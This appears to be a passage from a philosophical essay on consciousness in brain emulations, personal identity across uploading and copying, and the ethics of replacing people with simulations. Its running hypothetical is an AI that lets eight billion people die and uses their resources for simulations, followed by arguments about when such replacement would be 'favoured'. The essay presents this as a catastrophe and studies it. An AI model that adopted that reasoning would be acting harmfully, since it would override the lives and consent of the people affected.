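Block told Carroll he doesn't have strong evidence for a biological requirement and considers it about as plausible as the alternative. He said he doesn't think the material itself matters, so different ions in a different substance might serve the same function. His view therefore supports something weaker than the third claim. A machine with the right electrochemical mechanisms might be conscious without being alive, although an ordinary computer running Ines's emulation might not be conscious.

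Schwitzgebel complains in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* that biological naturalists don't always make clear which property they think animals have and computers lack, or why it matters. Block and Seth have narrowed the candidates, but neither has found a property that an otherwise accurate emulation would obviously need to have experience.

### Building the vat

Philosophers often imagine a brain kept in a vat, where a computer sends it signals that give it the same experiences as a brain in a body. Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?*, worked out what the vat would need.

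The vat would have to keep the brain floating in fluid that carried away waste, and keep recycling that fluid. It would need a blood supply, or something like one, that sent more to whichever regions were active, along with pumps, a source of oxygen and glucose, and some way to keep dozens of dissolved substances within narrow limits. No outside operator could manage this by following a schedule, because what the brain needs depends on what it has just done. The vat and the brain would have to regulate each other continuously. Thompson and Cosmelli concluded that a vat capable of this would be a substitute body.

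A 2019 experiment at Yale gives some idea of the equipment involved. Researchers pumped a blood substitute through pig brains four hours after the pigs had died, using a system that also had to oxygenate and filter the fluid. Some cells worked again. The brains showed no coordinated activity, though the fluid contained drugs that suppress neural firing.

Damasio had made a similar argument about signals. He suspected that a brain in a vat might have some kind of mind if somebody copied the inputs it normally gets from the body. But that would confirm that the brain needed such inputs, and he doubted that anyone could match the variety of states a body takes on in response to what its brain is thinking.

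These are good arguments that a living brain needs something very like a body. They are much weaker when applied to an emulated brain, which needs electricity and cooling but no glucose. The only thing it needs from a body is information, such as the hormone levels a real body would produce in response to bad news. Damasio's worry about matching the inputs still applies, but it is a worry about accuracy, because a program can calculate the states of the body and brain together. Even a perfect vat would support only the second claim, since pumps and oxygenators aren't alive.

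According to Thompson and Cosmelli, Block replies that causing an experience is different from being part of it. He thinks that if the right pattern of activity occurred in a brain, the experience would occur too, whatever the body was doing. Hanna writes in *Minding the Body* that the philosopher Andy Clark takes a similar position, suggesting that if experience depends on very fast processes, the body may be too slow to take part in them directly. Dreams seem to support Block and Clark, but only against theories that require movement or contact with the outside world. A sleeper can have a vivid experience of running while almost paralysed, but still has a beating heart and a brain that regulates it.

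### Heartbeats and broken connections

Experiments have found that signals from inside the body affect what people consciously perceive. In 2014, Hyeong-Dong Park, Catherine Tallon-Baudry and colleagues showed 17 people a ring so faint that they noticed it only about half the time. A scanner measured how strongly each person's brain responded to their heartbeats just before the ring appeared. When the response was stronger, people were more likely to see the ring, and they were better at telling whether it was there, not just more willing to say yes.

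In 2020, Esra Al and colleagues gave 37 people very weak electric pulses on the fingers. People noticed fewer of the pulses that arrived while the heart was contracting. This time, people were less likely to notice a pulse when their brain had responded more strongly to the preceding heartbeat. The two studies tested different senses, which may account for the difference, but together they show that a stronger signal from the heart does not always produce more awareness.

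Both studies support the first claim. They compare moments when people perceived something with moments when they didn't, and everyone was conscious throughout. An emulation of Ines with a simulated heart should show the same effects, and would be inaccurate if it didn't.

On the other side, injury and disease can cut off much of the traffic between brain and body:

| Condition | What the person loses | What still reaches the brain |
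|---|---|---|
| Complete spinal injury high in the neck | Feeling and movement in most of the body | Signals from the organs through the vagus nerve, which bypasses the spinal cord, and hormones in the blood |
| Locked-in syndrome | Nearly all voluntary movement, often except blinking and moving the eyes up and down | Much of the sensation from the body |
| Pure autonomic failure | Automatic responses, such as a racing heart under stress | Touch, movement and hormones |

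People with all three conditions remain conscious, but researchers agree less about how their emotions change. In 1966, the psychologist George Hohmann, who was himself paralysed, interviewed 25 men with spinal injuries. Many told him that they felt less fear and anger than before they were injured, and the loss was greatest in men whose injuries were highest on the spine. But in 1988, Kathleen Chwalisz and colleagues found that people with spinal injuries still reported intense emotions. Hohmann's results are weaker evidence because his participants had to remember how they had felt years earlier.

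Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues sent questionnaires to 168 members of a French association for people with locked-in syndrome and received 65 usable replies. Forty-seven respondents described themselves as happy and 18 as unhappy. The unhappiest members may have been less likely to reply, but nobody who read the answers could doubt that the respondents had experiences. Heims, Critchley and colleagues (2004) found that patients with pure autonomic failure performed normally on tests of social and emotional judgement.

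These cases count against any theory that experience needs a moving body or a full set of bodily signals. They aren't a strong test of the claim about signals, because some signals always get through. People with entirely mechanical hearts are also conscious, so a machine can replace at least one vital organ without ending consciousness, but their brains and the rest of their bodies are still alive.

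None of this evidence can settle the third claim, because every participant was alive. One theory is that life is necessary for experience, and another is that all conscious beings so far merely happen to have been alive. Both predict that a living person with a severed spinal cord will be conscious and that a living person's heartbeat may affect what they see. The results are equally likely under both theories, so they shouldn't change anyone's opinion about which is right.

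Seth points out that every conscious system we know of is alive, and thinks this makes his view no more speculative than functionalism. That seems fair, but every conscious system we know of also contains water and has ancestors on Earth, and few people think either is essential.

Seth describes new methods that could help show whether brains have the scale separation that an emulation relies on when it leaves out fine detail. Even if brains have it, a biological naturalist could still say that the omitted details produced experience.

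### What a simulated person needs around them

Thompson's *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience* relates mental life to three levels of bodily activity: regulating itself, sensing and acting on its surroundings, and dealing with other people. A simulated body at rest in an empty white room would provide only the first. Ines is concerned about her pupils, her rent and whether her novel is any good, and those concerns couldn't last long in a place with no school, landlord or readers.

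The AI can safely leave something out of the simulation if the people inside would have done the same things with it there. Distant stars can be points of light until somebody builds a good telescope, and the inside of a wall needs no detail until somebody drills into it. Ines's liver may not need individual cells, as long as the right chemicals enter her simulated blood at the right times. That shortcut is riskier if she is going to live for a thousand years, because nobody has ever seen a liver that old and the AI would have to guess how it behaved.

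Other simplifications would change the simulated people. If the AI left out germs, it would also remove sick days, much early grief and most of the reasons for hygiene. If it mended whatever broke, people would have no reason to save for repairs or learn to make them. A human world has to include obstacles such as tools that wear out, crops that fail and people who refuse to do what others ask. The AI might remove illness on purpose to learn how people would live without it. That would be a legitimate experiment about human possibilities, but the AI would have to keep track of what it had changed and not treat the results as evidence about ordinary life.

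Culture is also hard to replace with something simpler. The AI could supply every book, song and joke on record, but living cultures change in response to their members. Teenagers, for example, invent slang partly to annoy their parents, and it stops working once the parents use it. A fixed archive can't change in this way, and a language model could write new songs, but they might be rather similar to one another. Relying on these sources for a few centuries could leave simulated people with a much less varied culture than they would have made for themselves.

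### A simulated childhood

Suppose the AI wants to know how a girl called Marta would grow up in a town of 5,000 people where children vote from the age of six. It emulates Marta from birth, and then has to decide how to represent everyone else in the town.

Recordings would be the easiest substitute for parents to provide, but babies seem to notice when nobody is responding to them. In the 1980s, Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen had babies about two months old interact with their mothers over live video. When the babies later saw a replay of their mothers being just as warm, many turned away or became upset. Later attempts to repeat this had mixed results. Patricia Kuhl and colleagues (2003) found a similar pattern in learning. American nine-month-olds who spent twelve 25-minute sessions with Mandarin speakers became better at distinguishing Mandarin speech sounds, but those who only saw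 or heard recordings of the speakers did not.

The effects of unresponsive care can be severe. Researchers in Bucharest studied 136 young children living in institutions and moved a randomly chosen group of them to foster families. At four and a half, the average IQ was 81 in the foster group and 73 in the group that had stayed, compared with 109 among local children who had never lived in an institution. If Marta's simulated parents fed her and kept her warm but rarely answered her, the AI would be observing the effects of neglect, and might mistake them for effects of the voting law.

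Marta needs parents who respond to her, and behavioural models can do that. A baby can't tell whether the person smiling back feels anything. The models' faults are more likely to cause trouble, since simulated people so far have tended to be too alike and too sensible. Real parents get tired because they have bodies, and they lose their tempers over things that happened at work. Marta would learn about anger, and how people make up after a quarrel, from parents who were unusually reasonable about both. Errors in how her parents were simulated would become part of her character, and she might pass them on to her own children.

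The AI could also emulate her parents and brother, and use behavioural models for the rest of the town. At one megawatt per emulated person, the earlier estimate for modelling firing neurons, emulating all 5,000 people would take 5 gigawatts. Emulating only the family of four and modelling everyone else at one kilowatt each would take about 9 megawatts, less than 1/500 as much.

But nobody can say in advance which townspeople will matter. At twelve, Marta makes friends with a boy in her class whom the AI has run for years as only a behavioural model. Within a month he knows her secrets and has talked her out of voting with her parents. If the AI then decides to emulate him, it will have to invent a brain for him, with memories of a childhood that no emulated person ever had, consistent with everything Marta has seen him do. Many different brains would fit, and Marta's life might go differently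 with each. The AI could avoid the problem by emulating everyone from birth, but that would bring the power requirement back to 5 gigawatts.

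## Copies, continuations and merely possible people

Marta has only ever lived in the AI's computers, but Ines lived outside them for forty-one years before the AI scanned her. Suppose the simulated Ines is conscious and has a convincing body, school and landlord. She remembers Ines's childhood and continues the novel. She might be Ines, or a new person whose life began when the AI started the program.

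### The man who stayed on Earth

The British philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined a faster way of getting to Mars. A scanner on Earth destroys his body while recording the state of every cell. A radio signal carries the record to Mars, where another machine builds an identical body from new matter. The man who wakes up there remembers pressing the button and has the cut on his lip from that morning's shave. Some people think Parfit has travelled to Mars, while others think he has died and the machine has made a replica of him.

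Parfit then imagined a newer scanner that leaves the body intact. He talks by video to his replica on Mars, but the scanner has damaged his heart and he has only a few days to live. The replica tries to comfort him by promising to care for his wife and children and finish his book. Parfit called this the Branch-Line Case. It is hard to believe that this replica is Parfit, because when the man on Earth pinches himself, the replica feels nothing. Yet it is exactly like the one the older machine would have made.

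The AI's scanner also leaves people unharmed, so Ines is in much the same position as the man on Earth. She could watch on a screen as the simulated Ines types the next chapter, and then learn that the AI is about to switch off the water supply.

### Why two copies can't both be her

Let $I$ be Ines before the scan, and let $A$ and $B$ be two women whom the AI later runs from it. If each were numerically identical to Ines, they would be identical to each other:

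$$I = A \ \text{ and } \ I = B \quad\Rightarrow\quad A = B.$$

But $A$ and $B$ are two women, since one can die while the other goes on living. So at least one of them is not Ines. The AI made them in the same way from the same scan, so picking one would be arbitrary, which suggests that neither is Ines. But if the AI had run only $A$, many people would have accepted her as Ines, and $A$'s own relation to Ines would have been the same.

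The same problem arises without computers. In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, which reprints other parts of the book, Parfit notes that people have survived losing the use of half their brain. Surgeons have also treated severe epilepsy by cutting the fibres that join the two halves, and tests on these patients suggest that each half then has its own stream of consciousness. Parfit imagines that surgeons transplant each half of his brain into the body of one of his identical brothers. If only one transplant worked, he would survive. When both work, he asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" He doubts that surgeons will ever be able to divide the lower brain, but he considers that a technical obstacle. Anyone who rejects uploading only because it allows copies therefore also has to explain what happens to Parfit when both transplants work.

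### Ways to upload Ines

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) sorts methods of moving a mind onto a computer by what happens to the brain. Destructive uploading destroys the brain, for example by slicing and imaging it. Nondestructive uploading leaves it working. Gradual uploading replaces it neuron by neuron, as in his argument about consciousness. He also discusses reconstructive uploading, which builds a mind from records.

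According to psychological theories of identity, Ines survives as long as overlapping chains of memory, intention and character link her to a later person. She can be the same person she was at four without remembering that age, as long as she remembers being thirty, at thirty she remembered being twenty, and so on back.

Supporters of these theories disagree about what has to cause the links. Ines can survive as a copy made from a scan if any reliable cause is enough, but not if the cause must be a continuing brain. Parfit thought that any cause was enough, even an unreliable one. Teaching notes from the University of Notre Dame explain his view with the example of a patient who recovers after an operation and has no reason to regret that it usually fails.

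Psychological theorists usually deal with the problem of two copies by adding that continuity must not branch, meaning that only one later person may be continuous with Ines. Taken strictly, this implies that if the AI scans Ines while she sleeps and runs the copy, neither woman is Ines, because both are continuous with her. Strangely, the woman who wakes up in Ines's bed would then be a new person, even though nothing has touched her.

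Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory, published in 1981, avoids this result. It holds that a later person is Ines if she is similar enough to Ines, grew out of her, and continues her more closely than anyone else does. The woman in the bed has Ines's brain as well as her memories, so she is a closer continuer than the copy. If the scan destroys the brain, the copy becomes the closest continuer and may be Ines. If two candidates tie, neither is Ines.

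Bernard Williams objected to theories of this kind because he held that whether somebody is me should depend only on how that person is related to me, not on a trivial fact about someone else. Parfit illustrates the objection with a case in which a surgeon transplants half of Parfit's brain into his brother Jack while the other half is on its way to his brother Bill. On such theories, Parfit wakes up as Jack if someone drops Bill's half on a concrete floor, but as no one if nobody drops it.

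Other theorists think that a person survives only if a particular physical thing continues. On one version, this is enough of the brain to keep a person alive. Eric Olson argues that it is the whole living animal. The animal in Ines's chair has her brain and presumably thinks her thoughts. If Ines were something else, two thinkers would be sitting there, and she couldn't know which one she was. Olson concludes that Ines is the animal. On his view, she could survive the loss of a kidney but could not be sent by radio.

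Most people dislike what Olson's view implies about transplants. If surgeons moved Ines's cerebrum, the upper part of her brain, into another body, most people would expect her to go with it. On Olson's view, she would stay behind in the original body, alive but without thoughts. Parfit later proposed that a person is the part of the animal that does the thinking. Olson (2015) disputes this in *On Parfit's view that we are not human beings*.

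Michael Cerullo proposed in 2015 that identity can branch, so both the woman in the bed and the copy are continuations of Ines with an equal claim to her past. His proposal has to get around the proof that they can't both be identical to her, and David Lewis had offered a way to do that in the 1970s. As Parfit explains it, Lewis thought that two people had been there all along and had shared everything up to the division, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Before the scan, we would count them as one person for ordinary purposes. The drawback is that the number of people in Ines's kitchen today depends on whether the AI copies her next year.

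Parfit gave up the assumption behind all of these proposals, that identity is what we should care about. He thought the best description of his division was that neither brother would be him, but that this hardly mattered. Each brother would have everything that normally makes survival worth wanting, and the only thing wrong would be that there were two of them. He argued that treating division as death would be like refusing a drug that doubled your remaining years because you thought doubling them would kill you. He regarded the question of which brother he would be as empty, like asking which of two new parties was really the French Socialist Party after it split in 1881, because once we know how the split happened, there is nothing left to find out.

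Parfit (1987) applied this to the man on Earth with the damaged heart, and still called his prospect "about as good as ordinary survival". The replica never had the thoughts the man has had since the scan, including his fear of dying, so those few days will be lost when he dies. Parfit compared this loss to taking a sleeping pill that erases the memory of the last half-hour before sleep, which nobody regards as a kind of death. The comparison weakens as the time between the scan and death grows. If Ines lives for another ten years after the scan and has a daughter, the copy will never have met the child.

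A critic can accept Parfit's verdict on division without accepting his general conclusion. Mark Johnston argued that division is a strange exception in which it may be reasonable to care about people who aren't you. In ordinary life, identity and continuity go together, so we don't have to choose between them. The exception doesn't show that identity never matters.

Arnold Zuboff goes much further than any of them. According to his universalism, every experience belongs to the same subject, because an experience is mine just by feeling immediate and present, and all experiences feel that way to whoever has them. Ines is therefore the same subject as her copy, but also as everyone else. Zuboff supports this with an argument from probability. On the ordinary view, Ines exists only because one particular sperm met one particular egg, and earlier generations needed the same luck. If universalism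 is true, she was bound to exist as long as anybody did. He concludes that her existence is much better evidence for universalism than for the ordinary view. The obvious objection is that somebody was going to be born, and whoever it was could have made the same argument, just as any lottery winner could wrongly conclude that every ticket had won.

The table assumes that the copy is conscious and that the AI runs it only once.

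| View | Gradual replacement | Scan that destroys the brain | Scan that spares the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity without branching | Ines survives | She survives, if a scan is an acceptable cause | Neither woman is Ines |
| Closest continuer | Ines survives | She survives, if the copy is close enough | The living woman is Ines |
| Same brain | Depends on whether an artificial brain can be the same brain | She dies | The living woman is Ines |
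| Same animal | She dies when the animal does | She dies | The living woman is Ines |
| Branching identity | Ines survives | She survives | Both women continue Ines |
| Identity is not what matters | About as good as survival | About as good as survival | Each woman gives her something about as good as survival |
| Universalism | Ines survives | She survives | Both women are Ines, and so is everyone else |

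Only the last three views give Ines much hope if the AI runs the copy while she is still alive. The closest-continuer theory might give her some if the AI starts the program only after she dies, because the copy would then have no living rival.

### Chalmers's two arguments

Chalmers sets out one argument against surviving a destructive upload and one in favour. Applied to Ines, the pessimistic argument is:

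1. If the AI scans Ines without harming her, the copy is not Ines.
2. If the copy is not Ines in that case, it is not Ines when the scan destroys her brain either.
3. So Ines does not survive a destructive upload.

The optimistic argument starts from a slow replacement:

1. If surgeons replace 1% of Ines's brain each month with circuits that do the same job, she survives every month, so after 100 months she survives with an entirely artificial brain.
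2. If she can survive this over 100 months, she can survive it over hours, minutes or seconds, and finally all at once.
3. So Ines survives a destructive upload.

Both arguments look reasonable, but their conclusions contradict each other, so at least one premise must be false. Chalmers thinks an optimist should answer the first argument by treating a nondestructive upload as a division, in which Ines survives as both women. This raises practical questions, such as which of them owns her house. He thinks a pessimist should answer the second argument by arguing that the intermediate stages matter. If a ship's owner replaces one plank a year, it is still the same ship after the last original plank has gone, but an exact duplicate built from new timber is a second ship.

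A pessimist could instead deny that Ines survives every month of the slow replacement. Perhaps each 1% step kills her a little, even if no single step could kill her outright. But the matter in everyone's brain changes over the years, so this reply might imply that ordinary ageing is killing us in the same way.

Chalmers leans towards optimism but says he would hesitate to undergo a destructive upload. He is reasonably confident that a person would survive a gradual upload, especially if they stayed conscious throughout.

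### Does going slowly help?

Many people share that preference for gradual uploading. In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2015) argue that it is a mistake. Both are involved with organisations that promote brain preservation or emulation. They suppose that gradual replacement and scan-and-copy would produce artificial brains identical down to the last atom. They then compare each procedure with a third, instantaneous replacement, in which a master switch transfers every neuron's job at once to a device beside it.

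Scanning and copying a brain differs from replacing it instantaneously mainly in distance, because the new brain is across the room instead of inside the skull. Even in gradual replacement, each device must sit about 10 to 100 millionths of a metre from the neuron it replaces. Over 86 billion neurons, these distances add up to 860 to 8,600 kilometres. Wiley and Koene see no reason why a few more metres would cause the person to die.

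Instantaneous replacement differs from gradual replacement only in speed, and even a gradual replacement lasting 100 days would require the devices to replace about 10,000 neurons every second. If speed matters, then either Ines stops surviving at some exact speed, or a range of speeds produces a mixture, perhaps 70% Ines and 30% somebody new. Wiley and Koene find both ideas absurd, given that the finished brains are the same. They conclude that a person survives both gradual replacement and copying, or neither.

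Their argument depends heavily on the finished brains being the same, but whether something is the original often depends on its history. A forger's copy of a painting would still be a forgery even if it matched the original atom for atom. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* defends gradual uploading on roughly these grounds. It relies on a difference in what philosophers call immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier stages cause its own later ones. During a gradual replacement, Ines's working brain produces its own next state at every moment, and each new device joins it while it runs. When the AI makes a copy, her brain produces a file, and a machine that was never part of her uses the file to start a different system, possibly centuries later.

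Wiley and Koene could reply that this makes no detectable difference to the finished brain, and that we should prefer theories with fewer undetectable facts. But nobody could detect whether Ines had survived either, so the same objection applies to their view that she survives both procedures. Their argument is stronger when they ask people who trust only the slow method to explain what the slowness adds. Those people could cite immanent causation, but they would need to explain what happens to it when somebody flips the master switch.

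Even if Wiley and Koene are right, Ines has little reason to feel reassured, because someone who is sure that copying kills can use their argument to conclude that gradual replacement kills too.

### Scanned, rebuilt and invented people

All of these theories were designed for cases like Ines's, in which a detailed record of one person is copied directly into one or more successors. But many of the people in the AI's proposed simulations would not be anyone's successors.

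Chalmers thinks that rebuilding someone from records could be much like uploading them from a scan, if the result matched the original closely enough. In his example, Einstein is rebuilt, and an optimist would compare the result to Einstein waking from a long coma, while a pessimist would call it a copy. But the records of most dead people leave out nearly everything about them. Suppose the records of Ines's great-grandmother left only twenty yes-or-no facts about her unknown, far fewer than real records would. More than a million different women would fit those records ($2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$). The AI could simulate all of them, and exactly one would match her in every respect, but the AI couldn't tell which.

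This matching woman is a hard case for psychological theories. She seems to remember her first day at school, and everything she remembers about it happened, but part of the memory came from a guess rather than from that day. She may be the great-grandmother, brought back by luck, if any cause is enough for continuity, but if the cause has to be reliable, she is a stranger with some apparent memories that happen to be accurate. Most rebuilt people would not match the original person, so they are much weaker candidates for survival than scanned people.

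Invented people such as Marta continue nobody. Universalism is the only view in the table on which anyone now alive would be her.

Scans of people also cover fewer human possibilities than they seem to. The scan of Ines begins at forty-one, so the AI can use it to simulate what she might do next. To simulate her as a chemist, the AI would have to start from when she was about seventeen. It has no scan from then, so it would have to work backwards from her adult brain and guess at whatever she had forgotten. Even if it guessed correctly, the chemist would be a continuation of the girl Ines used to be, not of the schoolteacher who is about to die. If the AI changed something before Ines was conceived, it would probably get a different child, because conception is so sensitive to timing.

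New people would soon outnumber the scanned ones even in simulations of the future. If simulated people live and die at the usual ages, with thirty years between generations, a thousand-year run contains about 33 generations. Only the people alive at the start could have come from scans, so exploring what humans could become mostly means creating people who have never existed. An AI that described this as keeping humanity alive might be right about the species, but hardly any of the individuals in its simulations would be continuing a life begun outside the simulation.

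Suppose the AI instead lets the simulated Ines herself live for a thousand years. Parfit distinguishes continuity, which needs only an unbroken chain, from connectedness, which is the number of direct links between two times. If she loses 1% of her remaining links to the forty-one-year-old Ines every year, then after 900 years she keeps

$$0.99^{900} \approx 0.00012,$$

or about one link in 8,500. She would be continuous with Ines but would have almost nothing in common with her. This is not a special defect of simulation, since a living woman who reached that age would have the same problem.

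### One scan and a thousand lives

An AI that studies possibilities has little reason to run the scan only once. It could start a thousand copies of Ines, each in a town with its own laws, and watch their lives diverge.

If continuity must not branch, Ines may survive one run of her scan but not two. Parfit described a similar case in which a traveller wakes up on Mars and carries on with his life, until scientists on Jupiter's moon Io make another replica from the same record. On this view, the man on Mars stops being the traveller at that moment, although neither he nor anyone around him notices. The case becomes stranger if the AI runs its copies of Ines one after another. A woman could live and die in the first run, and whether she had been Ines could depend on whether the AI started a second run a century later.

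On the branching view, Ines continues as all thousand women, which makes it hard to say what she should expect. Suppose that 990 of the lives go well and ten are miserable. If Ines were to become exactly one of the women, chosen at random, she would face a 1% chance of misery and might accept the risk. But if all of the women continue her, she will certainly have ten miserable futures and 990 good ones. Parfit's view leads to a similar conclusion, because it gives her reason to care about each of the ten as much as she would normally care about herself. A person might therefore sensibly agree to be copied once but refuse to be copied a thousand times.

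Someone might reply that the AI has preserved Ines the way a library preserves a novel. Philosophers call the novel a type and each printed copy a token. Burning one copy doesn't destroy the novel, and Wiley and Koene suggest that a person is likewise an underlying pattern that can move from one brain to another. Williams also contrasted person types with person tokens, and Pomona College's *Reading Williams* (1999) notes that he and Anthony Quinton each thought his own theory of identity best explained why it makes sense to care about particular people.

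The comparison to copies of a novel works badly for people who love Ines. Her sister wants to see the woman she grew up with, and would not be satisfied with just any copy. The comparison also becomes less accurate as the simulations run. Printed copies keep the same words, but after twenty years under different laws the thousand women would share only their starting point. They would disagree about politics, love different people and have written different books.

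### What philosophers and the public say

In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers up to 100 questions, two of which bear directly on Ines. The percentages below, from PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, include everyone who accepted or leaned towards an answer, and exclude those who skipped the question or didn't know enough about it. Some people chose more than one answer.

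| Question as worded | Survival | Death | Other | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Teletransporter (new matter): survival or death?" | 35% | 40% | 26% | 1,575 |
| "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" | 27% | 54% | 19% | 1,016 |

The second question doesn't specify whether the emulation is conscious or whether the replacement is gradual. Some philosophers may have answered "death" because they think the emulation wouldn't be conscious, and others because they think it would be a different person. In the same survey, 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 27% rejected it or leaned against it. Doubts about conscious machines may therefore explain much of the gap between the two rows.

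Psychological views of identity were the most popular, with 44%, compared with 19% for biological views and 15% for the view that identity is a further fact beyond any physical or psychological continuity, such as having the same soul. But some philosophers who hold a psychological view still think teletransportation is death. Chalmers reports that in an earlier survey of 931 philosophers, in 2009, 67% of those with a psychological view thought it was survival and 22% thought it was death. Among those with a biological view, 12% thought it was survival and 70% thought it was death. Overall, 38% of respondents in 2009 chose survival and 31% chose death, but PhilPapers warns against comparing the two surveys directly because they sampled different populations.

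Studies of the public have mostly asked whether uploading is morally acceptable. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,007 people for *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* and found that approval was lowest among people who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their own lives mattered. Earlier studies, with 952 participants in total, found that people who value purity or are easily disgusted by sexual matters tended to condemn uploading, while science fiction fans and people anxious about death were more accepting.

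Approving of uploading is different from believing that people survive it. Someone might think Ines would survive and still find the procedure wrong, or think it would kill her but that she has a right to choose it. The results do show that attitudes to uploading vary with traits that have nothing to do with whether it works, such as reading science fiction, which may make the idea more familiar.

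Ordinary people may also be less troubled by copies than philosophers are. In 2018, Sara Weaver and John Turri reported several experiments in which participants consistently judged that one person existed in two places at once. These results give some support to the branching view as an account of how people talk, but they can't overturn the proof that two women can't both be numerically identical to the same woman. If people do think this way, they probably mean something looser than numerical identity by "the same person".

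### How the wording changes the answer

In *The Self and the Future* (1970), Williams showed that the same procedure can produce opposite reactions. In his first story, a machine swaps the memories and characters of two people, A and B. Beforehand, each learns that one of the resulting people will receive a large sum of money and the other will be tortured, and each has to choose selfishly who gets which. It seems sensible for A to want the money to go to the person with B's body, because that person will have A's memories. This suggests that people move to a new body when their memories and character do.

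In the second story, somebody frightens you by saying that he will torture you tomorrow. He adds that he will first erase your memories, then that he will give you false ones, and finally that the false memories will be those of another living person. None of this seems to make the torture less frightening, and some of it makes it worse. This suggests that you stay with your body. But the second story describes more or less what happens to A's body in the first. The main differences are that the storyteller says "you" throughout and leaves out what happens to the other person. Shaun Nichols and Michael Bruno later found in experiments that many people react in both ways.

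W. V. Quine had more general doubts about imaginary cases. He thought our words have no logical force beyond the needs that shaped them, and we have not yet needed a word for what happens to a traveller with two replicas. Parfit replied that such cases produce strong beliefs in most of us, and that these beliefs are about ourselves, not about words. He used the cases mainly to discover what people believe about their own survival, and then argued that some of those beliefs are false.

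That seems a reasonable use of them. If people's reactions conflict, as they do in Williams's stories, at least one must be mistaken, which is useful to know. The proof about two copies holds up well because it doesn't depend on how anyone tells the story. Beliefs about whether Ines survives when there is only one copy have much weaker support, because a change of wording might reverse them.

This would matter if the AI asked people for permission. It could offer to move Ines to a computer, where she would wake up healthy and have a thousand years to finish her novel. Or it could tell her that it would make a program that resembled her and then let her die of thirst. She might well agree to the first and refuse the second, even though both describe the same plan.

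## What would be lost if simulations replaced people

Suppose the AI lets eight billion people die without asking them, and spends the energy and materials they needed on more simulations. Suppose also that everyone in the simulations is conscious and lives at least as well as the people who died. Someone who believes that the simulated Ines is the same woman may say that the AI has only moved her, though without her permission. But the simulations also contain people like Marta, who are not continuations of any earlier person, and before long nearly everyone in them will be like her. The AI has replaced one population with another that is doing well. Most people will still think this is a catastrophe, but it is surprisingly difficult to explain why.

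### Hens and schoolteachers

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer discussed a similar exchange in *Practical Ethics* (1979). Defenders of meat-eating had long argued that the practice benefits pigs, because nobody would breed them if nobody ate bacon. If a farmer painlessly kills a hen that has lived pleasantly outdoors and hatches another that lives just as pleasantly, the farmyard contains as much pleasure as if the first hen had lived on. If pleasure is all that matters, the second hen makes up for the loss of the first. Philosophers call beings replaceable if the loss of one can be made up for in this way.

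Singer thought that hens might be replaceable if they have no idea of themselves as existing over time, but that people are not. Ines wants to finish her novel and to see her sister next summer. Killing her thwarts those wants, and creating somebody else with different wants doesn't satisfy hers. In a later edition, Singer compared a want to a debt. Satisfying the want pays off the debt, but nobody gets richer by borrowing money to repay it. On this view, the AI can't make up for killing Ines by creating a billion people and giving them whatever they want.

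Singer recognised an awkward consequence of this comparison. Everyone dies with some wants unsatisfied, so creating anyone, however happy, would leave a debt. That would count against simulating new people even if the AI killed nobody. Copies add a further complication, because a copy of Ines might satisfy some of her own wants. If she only wants the novel to exist, the copy can finish it for her. If she wants to write it herself, whether the copy can satisfy that want depends on whether it is the same person as Ines.

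Singer later favoured hedonistic utilitarianism, according to which only pleasure and pain matter in themselves. That makes it much harder to explain why a schoolteacher who dies painlessly is less replaceable than a hen.

### Better lives than ours

Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that replacing humanity would be the decent thing to do. He starts from the common belief that we shouldn't greatly harm future generations for a small benefit to ourselves, even if our choice changes who is born. When our choices determine who will exist, we can't make any particular future person better or worse off. We can only choose between a better-off group and a worse-off one. Shiller therefore sees no clear line between harming future generations and failing to benefit them, and concludes that we should greatly benefit them when this requires little sacrifice from us.

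He then assumes that we will be able to build artificial minds that have everything morally important about our own, but without ageing, cruelty or desires that can't be satisfied. They would live better lives than we do and might need fewer resources. He concludes that humanity should let itself die out and leave the Earth to them.

Shiller rules out force. Under his proposal, people would have fewer children, or none, and the last humans would have artificial company. His argument doesn't support an AI that kills Ines. It doesn't support simulating her either, because the simulated Ines would have all her faults. Shiller considers the objection that imperfections give human lives their depth, and replies that designers could give artificial people whatever amount of imperfection is best for them. But an AI that wants to know what humans could become needs people with human faults, in the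 amounts that humans have them. Shiller's argument implies that it should simulate happier beings instead.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) lists ways in which digital minds might get more well-being than humans from the same resources. They could think thousands of times faster, fitting more experience into each year. They could also feel better than humans do. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of having offspring, while no single meal improves those chances nearly as much, so evolution may have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. Designers could correct this imbalance, but a faithful simulation of a human would have to keep it.

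Digital minds might also need much less energy than humans. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, each month of human life would take as much energy as 120 months of digital life. Most of the estimates given earlier suggest that emulating a person would take more energy than sustaining one, but Shulman and Bostrom have mature technology in mind.

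In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds", Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom acknowledge that if there were already digital minds that gained far more well-being from resources than humans do, a simple utilitarian would have to give them everything and let humanity perish once humans stopped being useful. But they recommend a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. This would achieve 99.99% of what the utilitarian wants, and might achieve more than 90% of what humans want, because a civilisation of digital minds would be enormously rich. If they are right, even someone who cares only about total well-being would gain almost nothing from humanity's extinction.

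### Counting the lives

According to the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more well-being in total. Let $p$ be the probability that simulated people are conscious and $N$ the number of them, and suppose that every conscious life is worth the same. The total view then favours replacing everyone alive when

$$pN > 8 \times 10^9.$$

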